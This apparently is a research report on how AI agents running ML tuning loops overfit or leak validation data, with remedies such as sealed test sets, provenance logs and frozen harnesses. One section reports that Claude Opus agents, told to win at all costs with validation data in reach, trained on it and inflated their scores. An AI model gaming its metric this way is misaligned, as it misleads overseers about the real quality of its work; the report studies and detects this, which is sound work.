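The agent, an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus, received a single number for each model it submitted. The validation examples were not in its workspace, so it could not read them or train on them. Its neutral instructions were to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. The runs lasted up to several hundred iterations.

Validation and test scores stayed close together throughout on all eight datasets. This is the most direct evidence in this report on whether an agent overfits by reusing scores, and it is reassuring. It also fits the previous section's estimate that the best of 100 scores on 5,000 examples is only about 1.4 points too high, an estimate that would be lower if it accounted for how similar the candidates are.

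Next, Bertran, Roth and Wu tested how briefly someone could describe what the agent had found. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They saved a checkpoint each time the agent reached a new best validation score, which gave 41 checkpoints in all.
2. A second agent read the records of the search and described the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens.
3. A third agent, starting fresh, received this note and the training set. It had no validation data, no code from the first agent and no record of the search.
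4. The researchers scored the third agent's model on the validation set and counted a success if it was no more than 5% worse than the original, in relative terms.

The fresh agent succeeded at 38 of the 41 checkpoints. Allowing 64 tokens gave the same total. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10, where the short note left out important details.

The notes are terse and technical. One for CIFAR-10 gives the type of network, layer sizes, learning rate, batch size and little else. In a separate test on the language model, the original agent had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Fresh agents given notes as short as 16 tokens matched its results. Performance dropped sharply with 8-token notes, which no longer included the batch size and two details of the network's design.

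A language model already knows a lot about machine learning, so the fresh agent might have done well without any note. To check, the researchers left the note blank on six datasets. The fresh agent's results were then close to those of the first agent's first attempt and well short of those of its later attempts, so the notes did contain useful information.

The test can help detect overfitting because information about the validation set can reach the fresh agent's model only through the note. A 32-token note can recommend a larger batch size but cannot describe the quirks of 5,000 examples. If the fresh agent performs as well as the original, most of the original's success probably came from the general strategy.

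This doesn't rule out a few points of selection bias, though. At 94% accuracy, the fresh agent can fall 4.7 points short and still count as a match under a relative tolerance of 5%. The formal guarantee also covers only the fresh agent's model, not the original, as Bertran, Roth and Wu point out.

In another experiment they cut the feedback to one bit, so that the agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. They ran each condition three times. With one-bit feedback, the agent did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on the sealed test sets of all eight datasets. On the five classification tasks, validation and test accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The agent apparently needed to know mainly which changes helped, and could do without knowing by how much.

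### When the agent can read the examples

Bertran, Roth and Wu then tried to make the agent overfit. They put the validation examples and their labels in its workspace and told it to do whatever it took to maximize the validation score. They also shrank the validation set on five of the datasets (for CIFAR-10, from 5,000 images to 200) and used data with deliberately wrong labels on two of those five.

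The agents soon began training on the validation data. Some fine-tuned their models on it, some mixed it into the training set, and some switched to it entirely for a second phase of training. The researchers counted a checkpoint as overfitted if its validation score was more than 10% better than its test score, in relative terms, and 38 of the 102 checkpoints met that definition. The two scores usually agreed early in a run and separated once the agent started to exploit the validation examples.

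The short-note test caught all 38. Suppose an agent has trained on its validation set and scores 90% there, but only 75% on the sealed test set. A fresh agent gets the training set and a note of up to 128 tokens describing the strategy. The note can't contain the validation examples, and the fresh agent has no other access to them, so its model scores about 75% on both sets. The original agent's validation score is 20% higher than the fresh agent's, well above the test's 5% alarm threshold.

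The test also raised an alarm at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. Some of these alarms may have occurred because a note left out an important detail of an honest strategy, as happened three times in the ordinary runs. Some of the six checkpoints may also have been mildly overfitted. The study counts a checkpoint with a 7% gap between its validation and test scores as honest, but a fresh agent would probably fail to reproduce it.

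The perfect detection rate is unsurprising because the study looked for gaps above 10% with an alarm set at 5%. When the validation-specific part of such a large advantage disappears, the alarm is almost certain to go off. An overstatement of two or three points could easily fall below both thresholds. The method is still useful for finding an agent that has trained on its validation set, particularly when there is no sealed test set for comparison.

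The 38 overfitted checkpoints are also evidence about leakage more than about adaptive reuse. The agents' scores rose because validation examples entered training, which the rule against training on the validation set forbids. The experiment therefore shows what an agent may do if it can break that rule and is told to win at all costs, but not how misleading a score can be when the agent follows the rule.

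### Agents in Kaggle competitions

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a medal if its final submission clears the competition's threshold, and the main result is the percentage of attempts that earn a medal.

Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek R1, an open model. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. It wrote a script that trained a model and estimated its performance by five-fold cross-validation. Software around the agent then used the scores to decide which script to revise next. At the end, it submitted the solution with the best validation score.

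Toledo and colleagues studied AIDE, a system that always revises its current best script. For each point in the 24 hours, they calculated how many medals AIDE would have won if it had stopped there, once using its validation scores and once using the real test scores. The medal count based on validation scores rose throughout, while the count based on test scores leveled off and even fell slightly.

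The table shows how much higher the agents' medal rate would have been, in percentage points, if they had used the true test scores both to guide the search and to choose the final solution. AIRA is the team's own set of improved instructions for the agent.

| Agent | Search method | Gain in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIRA | Tree search, which sometimes returns to weaker candidates | 9.4 |
| AIRA | Evolutionary search, which keeps and combines several candidates | 12.4 |
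| AIRA | Greedy search, which always revises the best candidate | 15.0 |
| AIDE | Greedy search | 16.6 |

In another comparison, the agents searched with validation scores as usual, and test scores determined only which solution to submit. This alone added 9 to 13 points. It closed the whole gap for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for greedy search. So the agents had often built a better solution than the one they submitted, because noise in the validation scores had misranked the candidates. The loss was larger than the roughly 7 points that separated AIDE from the best AIRA agent on the same model.

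Still, any selection method that doesn't use test scores would probably recover less than the full 9 to 13 points. Picking the solution with the highest test score favors solutions that got lucky on the test set, just as the loop favors ones that got lucky on the validation set, so some of the extra medals would disappear on a third set of data.

A gain of 10 percentage points in the medal rate may also reflect a very small change in accuracy, because a fraction of a point can decide whether a submission wins a medal if many competitors have nearly the same score.

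Scoring errors, as well as noise, could have caused the gap. Each script computed its own validation score, so the candidates in a run were not all scored the same way. A script that split the data incorrectly could report a score that was too good, and the software would then select that script. Toledo and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited size of the validation data and don't separate the two causes.

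The AIRA agents kept improving past the 24-hour mark in runs of up to five days. Overfitting seems to have wasted some of what the search found without making further search useless.

### Tuning on fifteen items

The largest drop comes from the smallest tuning set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that improves a judge, a language model that grades other work. The judge rated software directories on a scale from 1 to 5. After each round, the loop rewrote the judge's instructions based on where its ratings differed from the reference ratings. With the final instructions, the judge matched the human ratings exactly 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

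These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the judge matched the same 12 in the full evaluation, it matched only 16 of the 39 directories that had not guided the tuning. That would be 41%, about half its rate on the 15 that had.

Chance can produce much of this. A judge that matches 51.9% of ratings in the long run will match at least 12 of 15 about one time in forty. Someone who tries two dozen independent sets of instructions therefore has a nearly even chance of seeing such a result, even if none of them affects the judge's accuracy.

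Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers rated the 15 tuning directories, but a model that Wahi's team had calibrated against those engineers rated the other 39. The judge may have agreed less with that model than it would have with the engineers.

Wahi also reports an example in which the gains from tuning carried over to held-out cases. A loop improved the instructions for an agent that edits contracts, using 81 cases for tuning and holding out 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. Wahi considers this the one result in the paper strong enough to support a claim about new cases. The evidence is still thin, because 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and Wahi notes that rerunning an unchanged test often moves the result by one case.

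### Repairing failures one at a time

An agent can also overfit by learning too specifically from individual mistakes. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write down lessons from failed tasks and use them later. The tasks included household chores in a text-based simulation, customer service and online shopping. Only the written lessons changed, not the underlying models. The agents saw only failed attempts, with no scores or correct answers.

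With the new lessons, the agents could solve some of the tasks they had just failed. But they improved little on unseen tasks, and in some cases got worse. Extending the run to 800 household tasks didn't change this.

Some of the lessons were wrong or too broad. In one example, sensible advice to go back before starting a new search became a rule to go back from every page of results. When the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, the agents fixed slightly more of the original failures, but in four of five setups they still did no better on unseen tasks than with no lessons. Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more.

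This study doesn't measure adaptive reuse, because the agents never saw a score. However, SkillOpt, one of the three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested, keeps a new set of lessons only if it improves a validation score. SkillOpt's performance on unseen tasks fluctuated less than the other two systems' did, but its gains there were also small.

The study is still relevant to loops that act on individual validation errors, as Pioneer Agent does when it adds training examples for its last failure patterns. If those examples fix only the cases that prompted them, the validation score will rise without any improvement on new inputs.

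### Why the results differ

The agent studies that measured a gap were run under very different conditions. The table omits the language-modeling task, whose validation set was a body of text.

| Study | Validation examples | What guided the search | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran, Roth and Wu, ordinary runs | 5,000 to 50,000 | One score or one bit per model | Validation and test scores stayed close |
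| Bertran, Roth and Wu, stress test | 200 to 5,000 | Scores and all examples | Gaps above 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| Toledo and colleagues | Varied by competition | Scores and all examples | 9 to 13 points of medal rate lost in the final choice |
| Wahi, judge | 15 | Scores and individual mismatches | 80% agreement in tuning, 51.9% overall |

The size of the validation set explains much of the difference between the extremes. The score of a judge that is right about half the time has a standard error of 13 percentage points on 15 items, while the score of a model that is 80% accurate has a standard error of 0.6 points on 5,000 examples. But none of these agent studies varied the size of the set while keeping everything else the same. The best evidence on size still comes from Cawley and Talbot and from Schneider and colleagues, who found that ordinary tuning programs chose more reliably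 when they had more data.

The more trials an agent runs, the more likely one of them is to score well on validation by luck. AIDE's validation and test results diverged over 24 hours, but in Bertran, Roth and Wu's ordinary runs they stayed close for up to several hundred iterations. The number of trials alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two studies.

The two studies may have measured different amounts of overfitting because they gave the agent different amounts of freedom. Both let the agent write its own training code, but Toledo and colleagues also let it write the code that computed the validation score, while Bertran, Roth and Wu did not. Neither study compared the two arrangements. Toledo and colleagues did compare search methods and found that greedy search lost the most to overfitting, but this doesn't test the effect of freedom, because the agent could write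 the same programs under every method.

Access to the examples is the only one of these conditions that any agent study varied by itself, and the studies only reduced it. Replacing a full score with one bit made no difference to the final models. When Bertran, Roth and Wu instead gave the agent access to the validation set, they also changed its instructions. On three datasets they changed nothing else, and the agents still trained on the validation data, so this can happen without a smaller validation set. It is unknown whether the agents would have done so under neutral instructions.

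Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of measure. An overstatement of one accuracy point would be barely noticeable in the experiments with short notes, but it could be enough to lose a medal in a close competition. Both studies can be right, because a score from several thousand examples can be accurate enough to show that a model is good but too noisy to pick the best of several good ones.

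Pioneer Agent falls between the cases the studies tested. It has ordinary instructions and open access to a validation set that it built itself, which contained only 164 problems for one task. To measure how much such an agent overfits, researchers could give one agent the same task with 200, 1,000 and 5,000 validation examples, with and without permission to read them. After each run, they could compare every new best model's validation score with its score on a sealed test set.

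## What it means to keep examples out of training

Pioneer Agent's rule against training on the validation set is easy to check, because a program only has to compare two files. The rule is also narrow, since a model can gain an unfair advantage on held-out examples without training on them.

### A stricter requirement

The plain rule is that no validation example appears in the training data. A stricter requirement has two parts.

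Validation examples are kept out of training if they affect the model only through their scores. If someone had secretly swapped the validation set for another from the same source, and the agent had received exactly the same scores, it should have produced the same training data, prompt and decision threshold. If any of these would have differed, information about the examples reached the agent by another route.

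The validation examples should also be no more similar to the training data than future inputs will be. A filter trained on a near-copy of a message will probably label that message correctly, even though nobody copied any examples between the training and validation files.

In 2023, before agents ran the tuning loop, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a taxonomy that sorts leakage into three groups: poor separation of training and test data, models that use information they would not have in practice, and test data that do not match the population of interest. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on a dataset of phishing websites, cites the taxonomy for cases where training and test data are not independent. An agent that reads its mistakes and then writes training examples fits loosely into the first group.

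The table lists seven routes, starting with the most obvious.

| Route | What reaches the model | Does the plain rule forbid it? | Main check or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy in the training set | The text and its label | Yes | Compare fingerprints of the texts |
| Near duplicate | Most of the text, usually the label | Not by its wording | Compare texts by wording and meaning |
| Same source, person or template | Features shared within the group | No | Split by group or by date |
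| Same generator model | The generator's habits | No | Validate on data from elsewhere |
| New example written after a validation failure | What the failure was about | No | Let the agent read other failures instead |
| Threshold or prompt tuned on the validation set | From a few bits to whole examples | No | Tune on separate data |
| Example met in pretraining | The text, perhaps the label | Only if it covers the base model's data | Use examples newer than the base model |

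### Copies and near copies

If the training file contains an exact copy of a validation example, the model can answer that example from memory. To find copies, a program can convert every text in both files to lower case, remove extra spaces and punctuation, and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts. Any fingerprint that occurs in both files marks a copy.

Pioneer Agent enforces the separation between training and validation examples when it builds a model from scratch, but not in production mode, where it repairs a model already in use. In production mode, it scores the repaired model on all the logged failures and trains it partly on corrected versions of the same failures. In one run on the CLINC150 dataset, a model had sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. The agent made 1,254 training examples from corrected failures and confusable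 variants, and the retrained model got 450 of the 453 right.

Atreja and colleagues present this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 failures. The new model also kept 197 of 198 answers that the old one had got right, so the training did little harm. But a correct answer to a request that was in the training data shows only that the training fixed that failure. The agent could have estimated accuracy on new requests of the same difficult kinds by keeping 150 of the failures out of the training data and scoring the model on those.

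Published datasets can contain copies too. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR Archive, a collection of 128 datasets for testing programs that classify time series. In 17 of them, at least one test series was identical to a training series. In the worst case the paper lists, 67 of the 180 test series were copies of training series. The copies inflated test accuracy on several datasets.

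Near duplicates are more common in spam, because senders produce many variants of one template. A random 80/20 split puts one message of a near-duplicate pair in training and the other in validation 32% of the time. If a validation message has two near duplicates, there is a 96% chance that at least one is in the training set.

Pioneer Agent's benchmark of simulated production logs may put variants of the same example in both the training and test data. By default, it adds near-duplicates at a rate of 5% and exact duplicates at 3%, then splits the logs 70/30 for training and testing. Atreja and colleagues do not mention keeping variants of an example on the same side of the split.

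Jaccard similarity is a common measure for finding near duplicates. It is the number of elements two texts share divided by the number of distinct elements in the two combined. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) removes exact copies of emails by hash, then groups emails with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.80 and keeps the longest in each group. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the pipeline uses MinHash, which gives each text a short signature. The share of matching entries in two signatures approximates the texts' Jaccard similarity, and a program only has to compare texts whose signatures partly match.

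A threshold that suits emails may be too strict for text messages. Suppose two messages have ten distinct words each. If they differ in one word, they share 9 of 11 distinct words, for a similarity of 0.82. If they differ in two, perhaps the prize and the phone number, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67, and a threshold above that would miss the pair.

Comparing messages by meaning catches more of these pairs. An embedding model turns each message into a list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing the lists can match a scam with its paraphrase, but it will also match thousands of innocent variations on "I'm running late." Someone has to review the pairs near the similarity threshold and decide which are really copies.

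When a training example and a test example are too similar, the developer can delete either one. *PhreshPhish* drops test pages that are too similar to any training page, because it is usually unclear which phishing sites came from the same kit. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024), a study of social media datasets, deletes the training copy and leaves the test set unchanged. Deleting the training copy suits a tuning loop better, because the validation set stays the same as the agent adds data.

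The same study measures how much the copies affect the score by training one model with them and one without, then scoring both on the same test posts. The model trained without the copies also has less training data, which could lower its score by itself. Deleting an equal number of random posts from the other model's training set would control for this.

Checking for overlap only at the start isn't enough, because the agent keeps adding data. Public SMS datasets overlap heavily. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the SMS Spam Collection, which Pioneer Agent used, combines three older datasets. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) uses the "Super SMS Dataset" of 67,010 messages, which includes the SMS Spam Collection. An agent that searches the web for more spam and downloads the larger dataset could add most of its validation set to the training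 data without opening the validation file.

The program that compares new training data with the validation set should run outside the agent's control and report only how many examples it removed. If it listed the removed examples, the agent could submit many candidates and use the list to learn what the validation set contains.

### The same sender, template or generator

Two messages can be different enough to pass any duplicate check and still be related. If one person's messages are in both the training and validation sets, a filter can learn that anything in that person's style is harmless. A rule that only keeps the validation messages themselves out of training allows this, and the validation score will overstate how well the filter handles messages from new people.

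*Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) acknowledges that its baseline split 43,741 messages at random without removing near duplicates, so the same sender and template can appear in both parts. The phishing pipeline avoids this by putting all messages from a campaign on the same side of the split. It identifies a campaign by the subject line and the first hundred characters of the message, then checks that no campaign appears on both sides. A spammer who varies the opening words would defeat this method, but it catches the obvious duplicates.

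The right grouping depends on what the model is for. In another 24 of the UCR datasets, *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* found that the split did not fit the task. In one, the task is to recognize hand movements in new people, but all five people appear in both the training and test data. If the task were to identify a known person, the test set would need new recordings of the same people. For 65 of the 128 datasets, the information needed to check the sources is missing, and comparing text cannot replace it.

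Splitting by date is an alternative when the groups are unknown. The model trains on older messages and is tested on newer ones, as in real use. Some campaigns will continue across the cutoff, which is realistic if the filter will keep receiving messages from them. But spam changes, so a lower score after a date split can reflect new kinds of spam as well as less leakage. The messages in the *SMS Spam Collection* are not in chronological order (Almeida and Hidalgo, 2011), so their order in the file can't substitute for dates.

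Synthetic data can also give the training and validation sets a shared source. If one language model writes the messages in both sets, the filter may learn patterns in that model's writing, such as a deadline in every scam message. The filter would then score well on other messages from the same model but could fail on scams written by people.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, a model that checks whether an AI agent's proposed action follows a policy, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. They drew the training data from 698 simulated scenarios and the test data from 254 others. They removed examples whose meaning was duplicated across the two sets, and never used test results to guide training. After ten rounds, violating actions got past the guard in 8.22% of attacks in test scenarios from familiar groups and 7.89% in those from new groups.

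These similar results suggest that the guard did not depend on particular scenarios. They are weaker evidence on whether it depended on the generator, because all the scenarios come from one simulated world, and the training and test cases share ten families of policies and one construction process. A few hundred real policies and requests would test this directly. If real examples are scarce, they are usually better used for validation than for training.

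### Reading the mistakes

Pioneer Agent's spam-detection run shows how a loop can keep validation examples out of training and still leak information from them. The agent split the 5,574 messages of the SMS Spam Collection 80/20, which left about 1,115 for validation. It trained four filters in parallel, and the best made five errors and had an F1 score of 0.9834. The agent then studied the remaining errors and added training examples aimed at them in three rounds of 26, 12 and 17. These 55 examples enlarged the training set by 1.2%, and the F1 score rose to 0.9967.

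If a filter catches $c$ spam messages and makes $e$ errors, counting both missed spam and false alarms, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + e}.$$

With five errors, a score of 0.9834 means that the filter caught 148 spam messages (296/301 = 0.9834). The paper doesn't give the final number of errors, but 0.9967 fits one error and about 150 spam messages caught (300/301). With two errors, the filter would have had to catch about 300, but a fifth of the collection's 747 spam messages is only about 150. The three rounds therefore reduced the number of errors by about four, which raised accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

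The drop from five errors to one is weak evidence of improvement. If an untuned filter made one error on 1,115 messages, a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate would run from almost zero to 0.50%. That interval includes the earlier filter's error rate of 0.45%.

The CLINC150 run shows how easily results on a few cases can change. The agent added 17 examples aimed at two remaining failures, but the score fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, a loss of about four cases, so it rolled the change back. An agent that keeps or discards changes by this rule will keep four-case gains that are due to luck while discarding losses that are also due to luck.

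Choosing the best score is only part of the problem, because the agent also used the content of the errors. This can bias the score even if the agent copies no messages. Suppose a filter gets 0.45% of all messages wrong, with the errors spread evenly across 500 rare kinds. It makes five errors on the validation set, almost certainly all of different kinds. The agent reads them and writes new examples so good that the filter never makes those kinds of error again.

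The validation errors fall from five to zero. But 495 of the 500 kinds remain, so the true error rate falls by only 1%. If there had been ten kinds, the same work would have removed about 41% of the true errors. The validation score is perfect in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much the true error rate fell. The score is biased because the agent fixed exactly the errors in the validation set and then tested the fixes on the same messages.

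So the 55 examples may have made a better filter, especially if the five errors belonged to common patterns. Atreja and colleagues don't report a score on messages the agent had not studied. They also leave out several details that affect how seriously to take the result:

- where the 55 examples came from, and how closely they resembled the messages that prompted them
- whether the split kept duplicates and related messages together
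- how many filters the agent scored, since the results table gives ten iterations while the description covers four initial jobs and three later rounds
- why the search went on, since 0.9834 already exceeded the default gate of 0.96 (the agent can set its target from published results instead, which may be the reason)

Duplicates in the collection are a smaller concern. Its compilers checked whether merging older datasets had introduced near-duplicates and concluded that it had not. That check may have missed duplicates already inside one of the older datasets, and a random split would put copies of many of those messages on both sides of the split. *On Detecting Messaging Abuse in Short Text Messages* (2014) reports that earlier SMS spam datasets, including one by Almeida's group, shrink to fewer than 2,500 messages once duplicates are removed. That figure covers more than one dataset, so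 much of the shrinkage may come from overlap between them.

The exact number of duplicates matters little here. Even if half the validation messages had copies in the training set and the first filter got all of those right, its five errors on the rest would mean an error rate of 0.9% instead of 0.45%, which is still good. Duplicates also can't easily explain the gain of four messages, because they were there before the extra examples were added.

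Text comparison is a poor way to detect this route, because a new example can train the model to fix a failure without repeating the failed message's words. A better check uses a sealed test set the same size as the validation set. For each added example, a program finds the most similar message across both sets. If the agent learned nothing from reading the validation messages, the closest match should come from each set about half the time. For 55 independent examples, that means about 27 or 28 matches in the validation set, and 40 would be strong evidence of leakage. Examples written in response to the same failure are not independent, so the program should count each failure once.

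A provenance log, which records where each training example came from, is more direct. Pioneer Agent keeps a log of dataset versions, proportions, quality decisions and scores, though Atreja and colleagues did not publish the raw logs. To reveal leakage, the log would also need to record, for each example, its source, the model and prompt that produced it, and the held-out failures the agent had read before producing it.

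Such a log would also clarify what Atreja and colleagues mean when they write that the best model for multiple-choice science questions was trained partly on "validation data." The paper doesn't specify, but they probably mean the benchmark's own published validation portion, which the agent could use if its held-out questions came from elsewhere.

### Thresholds and prompts

A decision threshold is the score above which a model acts, for example by marking a message as spam. It isn't a training example, so the basic rule of keeping validation examples out of training does not cover it.

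Pioneer Agent tuned a model on CoNLL-2003, a set of news texts in which a model has to mark names of people, places and organizations. The original model marked far too much, with 11,367 false positives and 1,890 missed names. The agent added many training passages without names, tried a larger model, and tested thresholds for marking a name above the usual 0.5, settling on 0.99. Together, these changes raised F1 from 0.345 to 0.810.

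Atreja and colleagues don't state which data the agent used to compare thresholds. If it used the inputs behind the final score, it fitted the threshold to them, but this can explain only a little of the reported 46.5-point gain. Suppose the agent tried 99 thresholds on each of two models that had not trained on these inputs. For 198 fixed candidates and 3,020 logged inputs, the guarantee for a fixed list gives a margin of about 4 points of accuracy. This is only a rough guide for F1, which is not an average over inputs. Neighboring thresholds give nearly the same answers, which makes the likely overstatement smaller.

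The threshold could also come out too high if the agent compared candidates only on the logged failures. The old model failed mostly by marking too much, so its failures favor a higher threshold. On CoNLL-2003, 2,740 of the 3,020 inputs were failures, so the logged failures were close to the full set. Choosing a threshold this way would be much riskier on CLINC150, where only 15% of the inputs were failures. A larger worry for CoNLL-2003 is that production mode trains on corrected failures, as described above.

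A prompt can contain much more information than a threshold. On a dialogue summarization task, Pioneer Agent's largest gain came from replacing "summarize this dialogue" with a request for one to three brief sentences in the third person that gave the main outcome. That instruction applies to any dialogue, but a prompt can also contain worked examples. If one of them comes from the validation set, the model gets the answer without any training. The ban on validation examples should therefore cover everything the model reads, including its prompt and any documents it can look up.

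### Examples the base model already knows

Most tuning loops start from a base model that another organization has trained on a huge collection of text. That text may have included a public benchmark and its answers, and the agent might never find out, even if it keeps its own training and validation files separate.

Pioneer Agent tuned its models on well-known public datasets. In the spam run, the base model's F1 score of 0.159 suggests that it could not simply recall the labels. This doesn't rule out earlier exposure to the data, because fine-tuning can make a model use knowledge it did not show before. The model that generates training examples may also have memorized held-out items and could reproduce them in the training set. Comparing the generated examples with the validation set would catch close copies.

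One test is to give a language model the first half of a held-out text and ask for the rest. A long exact match is evidence that the model saw the text in training, but a failure to reproduce it proves little. The test also doesn't work for models that only assign labels, such as the spam filter here.

Fresh examples are more reliable. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) trained a model to write drawing code that reproduces an image, and collected 1,095 examples available from 2026 onward to evaluate it. This protects against the base model having already seen the examples if its training data end before 2026 and the examples are not reposts of older drawings. Developers can't always check when the training data end, because many companies disclose little about their data.

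Exposure does less harm to a comparison between two versions of the same base model, because both have the same history. It matters more for a claim about how well the final model will work on new inputs, or for a choice between base models with different histories.

### Failures the agent may read

One objection is that the loop exists to learn from failures. An agent that receives only a score has to guess what went wrong, whereas a person would look at the mistakes. For example, Pioneer Agent diagnosed the false names in CoNLL-2003 and concluded that it should add passages without names, which it could not have worked out from a score alone.

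The developer can let the agent read failures by dividing the held-out data into a development portion and a validation set. The agent may read the development portion and even train on it later, but it sees only its scores on the validation set, which measures its progress. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessMinusMinus*, used a three-way split of this kind while revising the software that runs coding agents. They divided the 164 HumanEval problems into 33 for guiding revisions, 33 for choosing between finished candidates, and 98 for the final test. Tian and colleagues similarly used 150 of their new examples to choose a checkpoint and study the model's behavior, and kept the other 945 for the final evaluation.

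The drawback of splitting the examples is that each portion is smaller. With 33 validation problems, one problem changes the score by about 3 percentage points. A small development portion also leaves few mistakes to read when the model is very accurate. A spam filter that is wrong on 0.45% of messages will misclassify about two messages in a development portion of 400.

Five-fold cross-validation on the roughly 4,460 training messages can supply more errors, because the agent can read those made on each held-out part. At the same error rate, it would find about 20, four times as many as Pioneer Agent found in its validation set. The cross-validation filters train on slightly less data than the full filter, so they will make some errors that it doesn't. Training the five extra filters also takes time, but only 2 to 5 minutes each for this type of model.

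For the spam example, the whole procedure would be:

1. Before the agent starts, a person or a separate program groups related messages and divides the groups into training data, a validation set and a sealed test set.
2. The agent finds errors by cross-validation on the training data and writes new examples in response.
3. A program that the agent can't edit removes new examples that are too close to the validation or sealed test messages.
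4. The agent trains on what remains and receives only a score from the validation set.
5. After the last choice, someone scores the final filter once on the sealed test set.

This arrangement also shows whether the agent's repairs are too specific. If the kinds of errors the agent has read disappear but the validation score does not improve, the new examples have probably fixed only the cases that prompted them. Pioneer Agent's spam run used one measurement for both, so the agent could not have noticed this problem.

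The owner of a deployed model may want to fix the logged failures themselves, in which case training on all of them is reasonable. The owner should then report the share of those failures that the new model gets right as a repair rate, next to a score on requests that the agent has not read.

The separation works only if the agent can't open the validation set. An instruction not to read the file won't ensure that, particularly if the agent looks for the answers. Each score also reveals a little about the validation set, so the agent's access to scores must be limited too.

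## What it means to keep a validation set fixed

Keeping validation examples out of training makes each score a fairer test of its model. But a tuning loop compares scores, sometimes across weeks of runs, and a comparison is fair only if nothing but the model changed between measurements. The examples therefore need to stay fixed, and so do several other parts of the evaluation harness that can change a score just as much.

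### What to freeze

Suppose an agent scores one spam filter on Monday and another on Friday. The difference between their scores reflects the filters only if everything in this table stayed the same.

| Part | What a change can do | How to pin it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Easier messages raise every score | Hash of the file |
| Labels | The same answer becomes right or wrong | Hash of the file |
| Split | Messages move between training and validation | Saved list of message IDs |
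| Metric code | The same answers produce a different number | Hash of the code, versions of its packages |
| Output parser | Garbled answers start to count as right, wrong or missing | Hash, and a count of parsing failures beside each score |
| Judge model and its prompt | The same output gets a different grade | Stored weights or exact version, hash of the prompt |
| Sampling and run settings | The same model gives different outputs | Saved settings, including random seeds, time limits and retries |
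| Score gate | "Passed" changes its meaning | A number written down before the first run |

Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (*Best Practice*, 2026), written for a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators always to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare models. It allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance. For a tuning loop, this means that a system prompt the agent is tuning should be treated as part of the model, while one that the task requires is part of the harness. Atreja and colleagues describe a Pioneer Agent run in which accuracy fell to 11% because the evaluation left out the required system prompt.

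The software around a model can also change its score. In *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) ran four models on the same 68 office-style tasks under four releases of OpenClaw, a program that gives models tools and carries out their actions. One model's score moved by 0.052 across releases on a scale from 0 to 1, while the largest gap between different models under any one release was about 0.041. Some of this is probably ordinary run-to-run variation, since the models Xiao tested passed 66% of these tasks at least once in three attempts but only 29% on all three. A loop that keeps any improvement will keep a higher score whatever caused it, so a software update halfway through a run could decide which model is selected.

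### How replacing a few items creates a gain

Suppose a filter labels 470 of 500 validation messages correctly, or 94%. It gets 455 of the 460 ordinary messages right, but only 15 of the 40 hard ones, such as genuine delivery notices that look like scams.

While tidying the data, the agent decides that 12 of the hard messages the filter got wrong are too ambiguous to be useful, and replaces them with ordinary ones. The filter labels all 12 replacements correctly, which raises its score to 482 out of 500, or 96.4%. That clears a gate of 0.96, although the filter has not changed.

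The agent then trains a second filter, which scores 96.0% on the new set. The log still shows 94% for the first filter, so the second appears to be two points better and the agent keeps it. But the first filter would have scored slightly higher than the second on the new set.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't pick out the filter's mistakes. Replacing 12 of the 40 hard messages at random would raise the score by about 1.5 points.

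*MAGNET* may be a real example of a validation set that changed between versions. Its loop built three versions of a system that predicts the direction of cryptocurrency prices, using 14 days, one year and 6.5 years of data. The share of correct predictions rose from 41.0% to 51.8% and then 54.9%. The paper measured accuracy on held-out periods, and if those periods grew along with the data, each version was tested on a different period. Prices in one fortnight can be unusually hard to predict, so some of the 13.9-point gain may come from the change of period. Scoring all three versions on the same later weeks would have shown whether the system itself had improved.

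### A judge model that changes

Many tasks have no answer key, so the harness uses a language model as a judge. Developers tend to replace the judge when a newer version comes out and leave everything else alone.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of such a swap. It compared older and newer versions of three open-weight judges on the same 348 research proposals, with the same scoring instructions. Moving from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new judge gave a single score to 93% of the proposals. The output still looked normal because the new judge wrote a specific justification for each proposal and every score parsed correctly.

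Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- The scores all move up or down but keep their order. A developer can calibrate, which means working out a conversion from old scores to new ones.
- Some items trade places. No conversion can recover this, so the new judge has to grade the old outputs again.
- The judge stops telling good items from bad ones, as Mistral-Small did. The developer should not use it.

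They propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a stratified set of reference items before trusting it with anything important.

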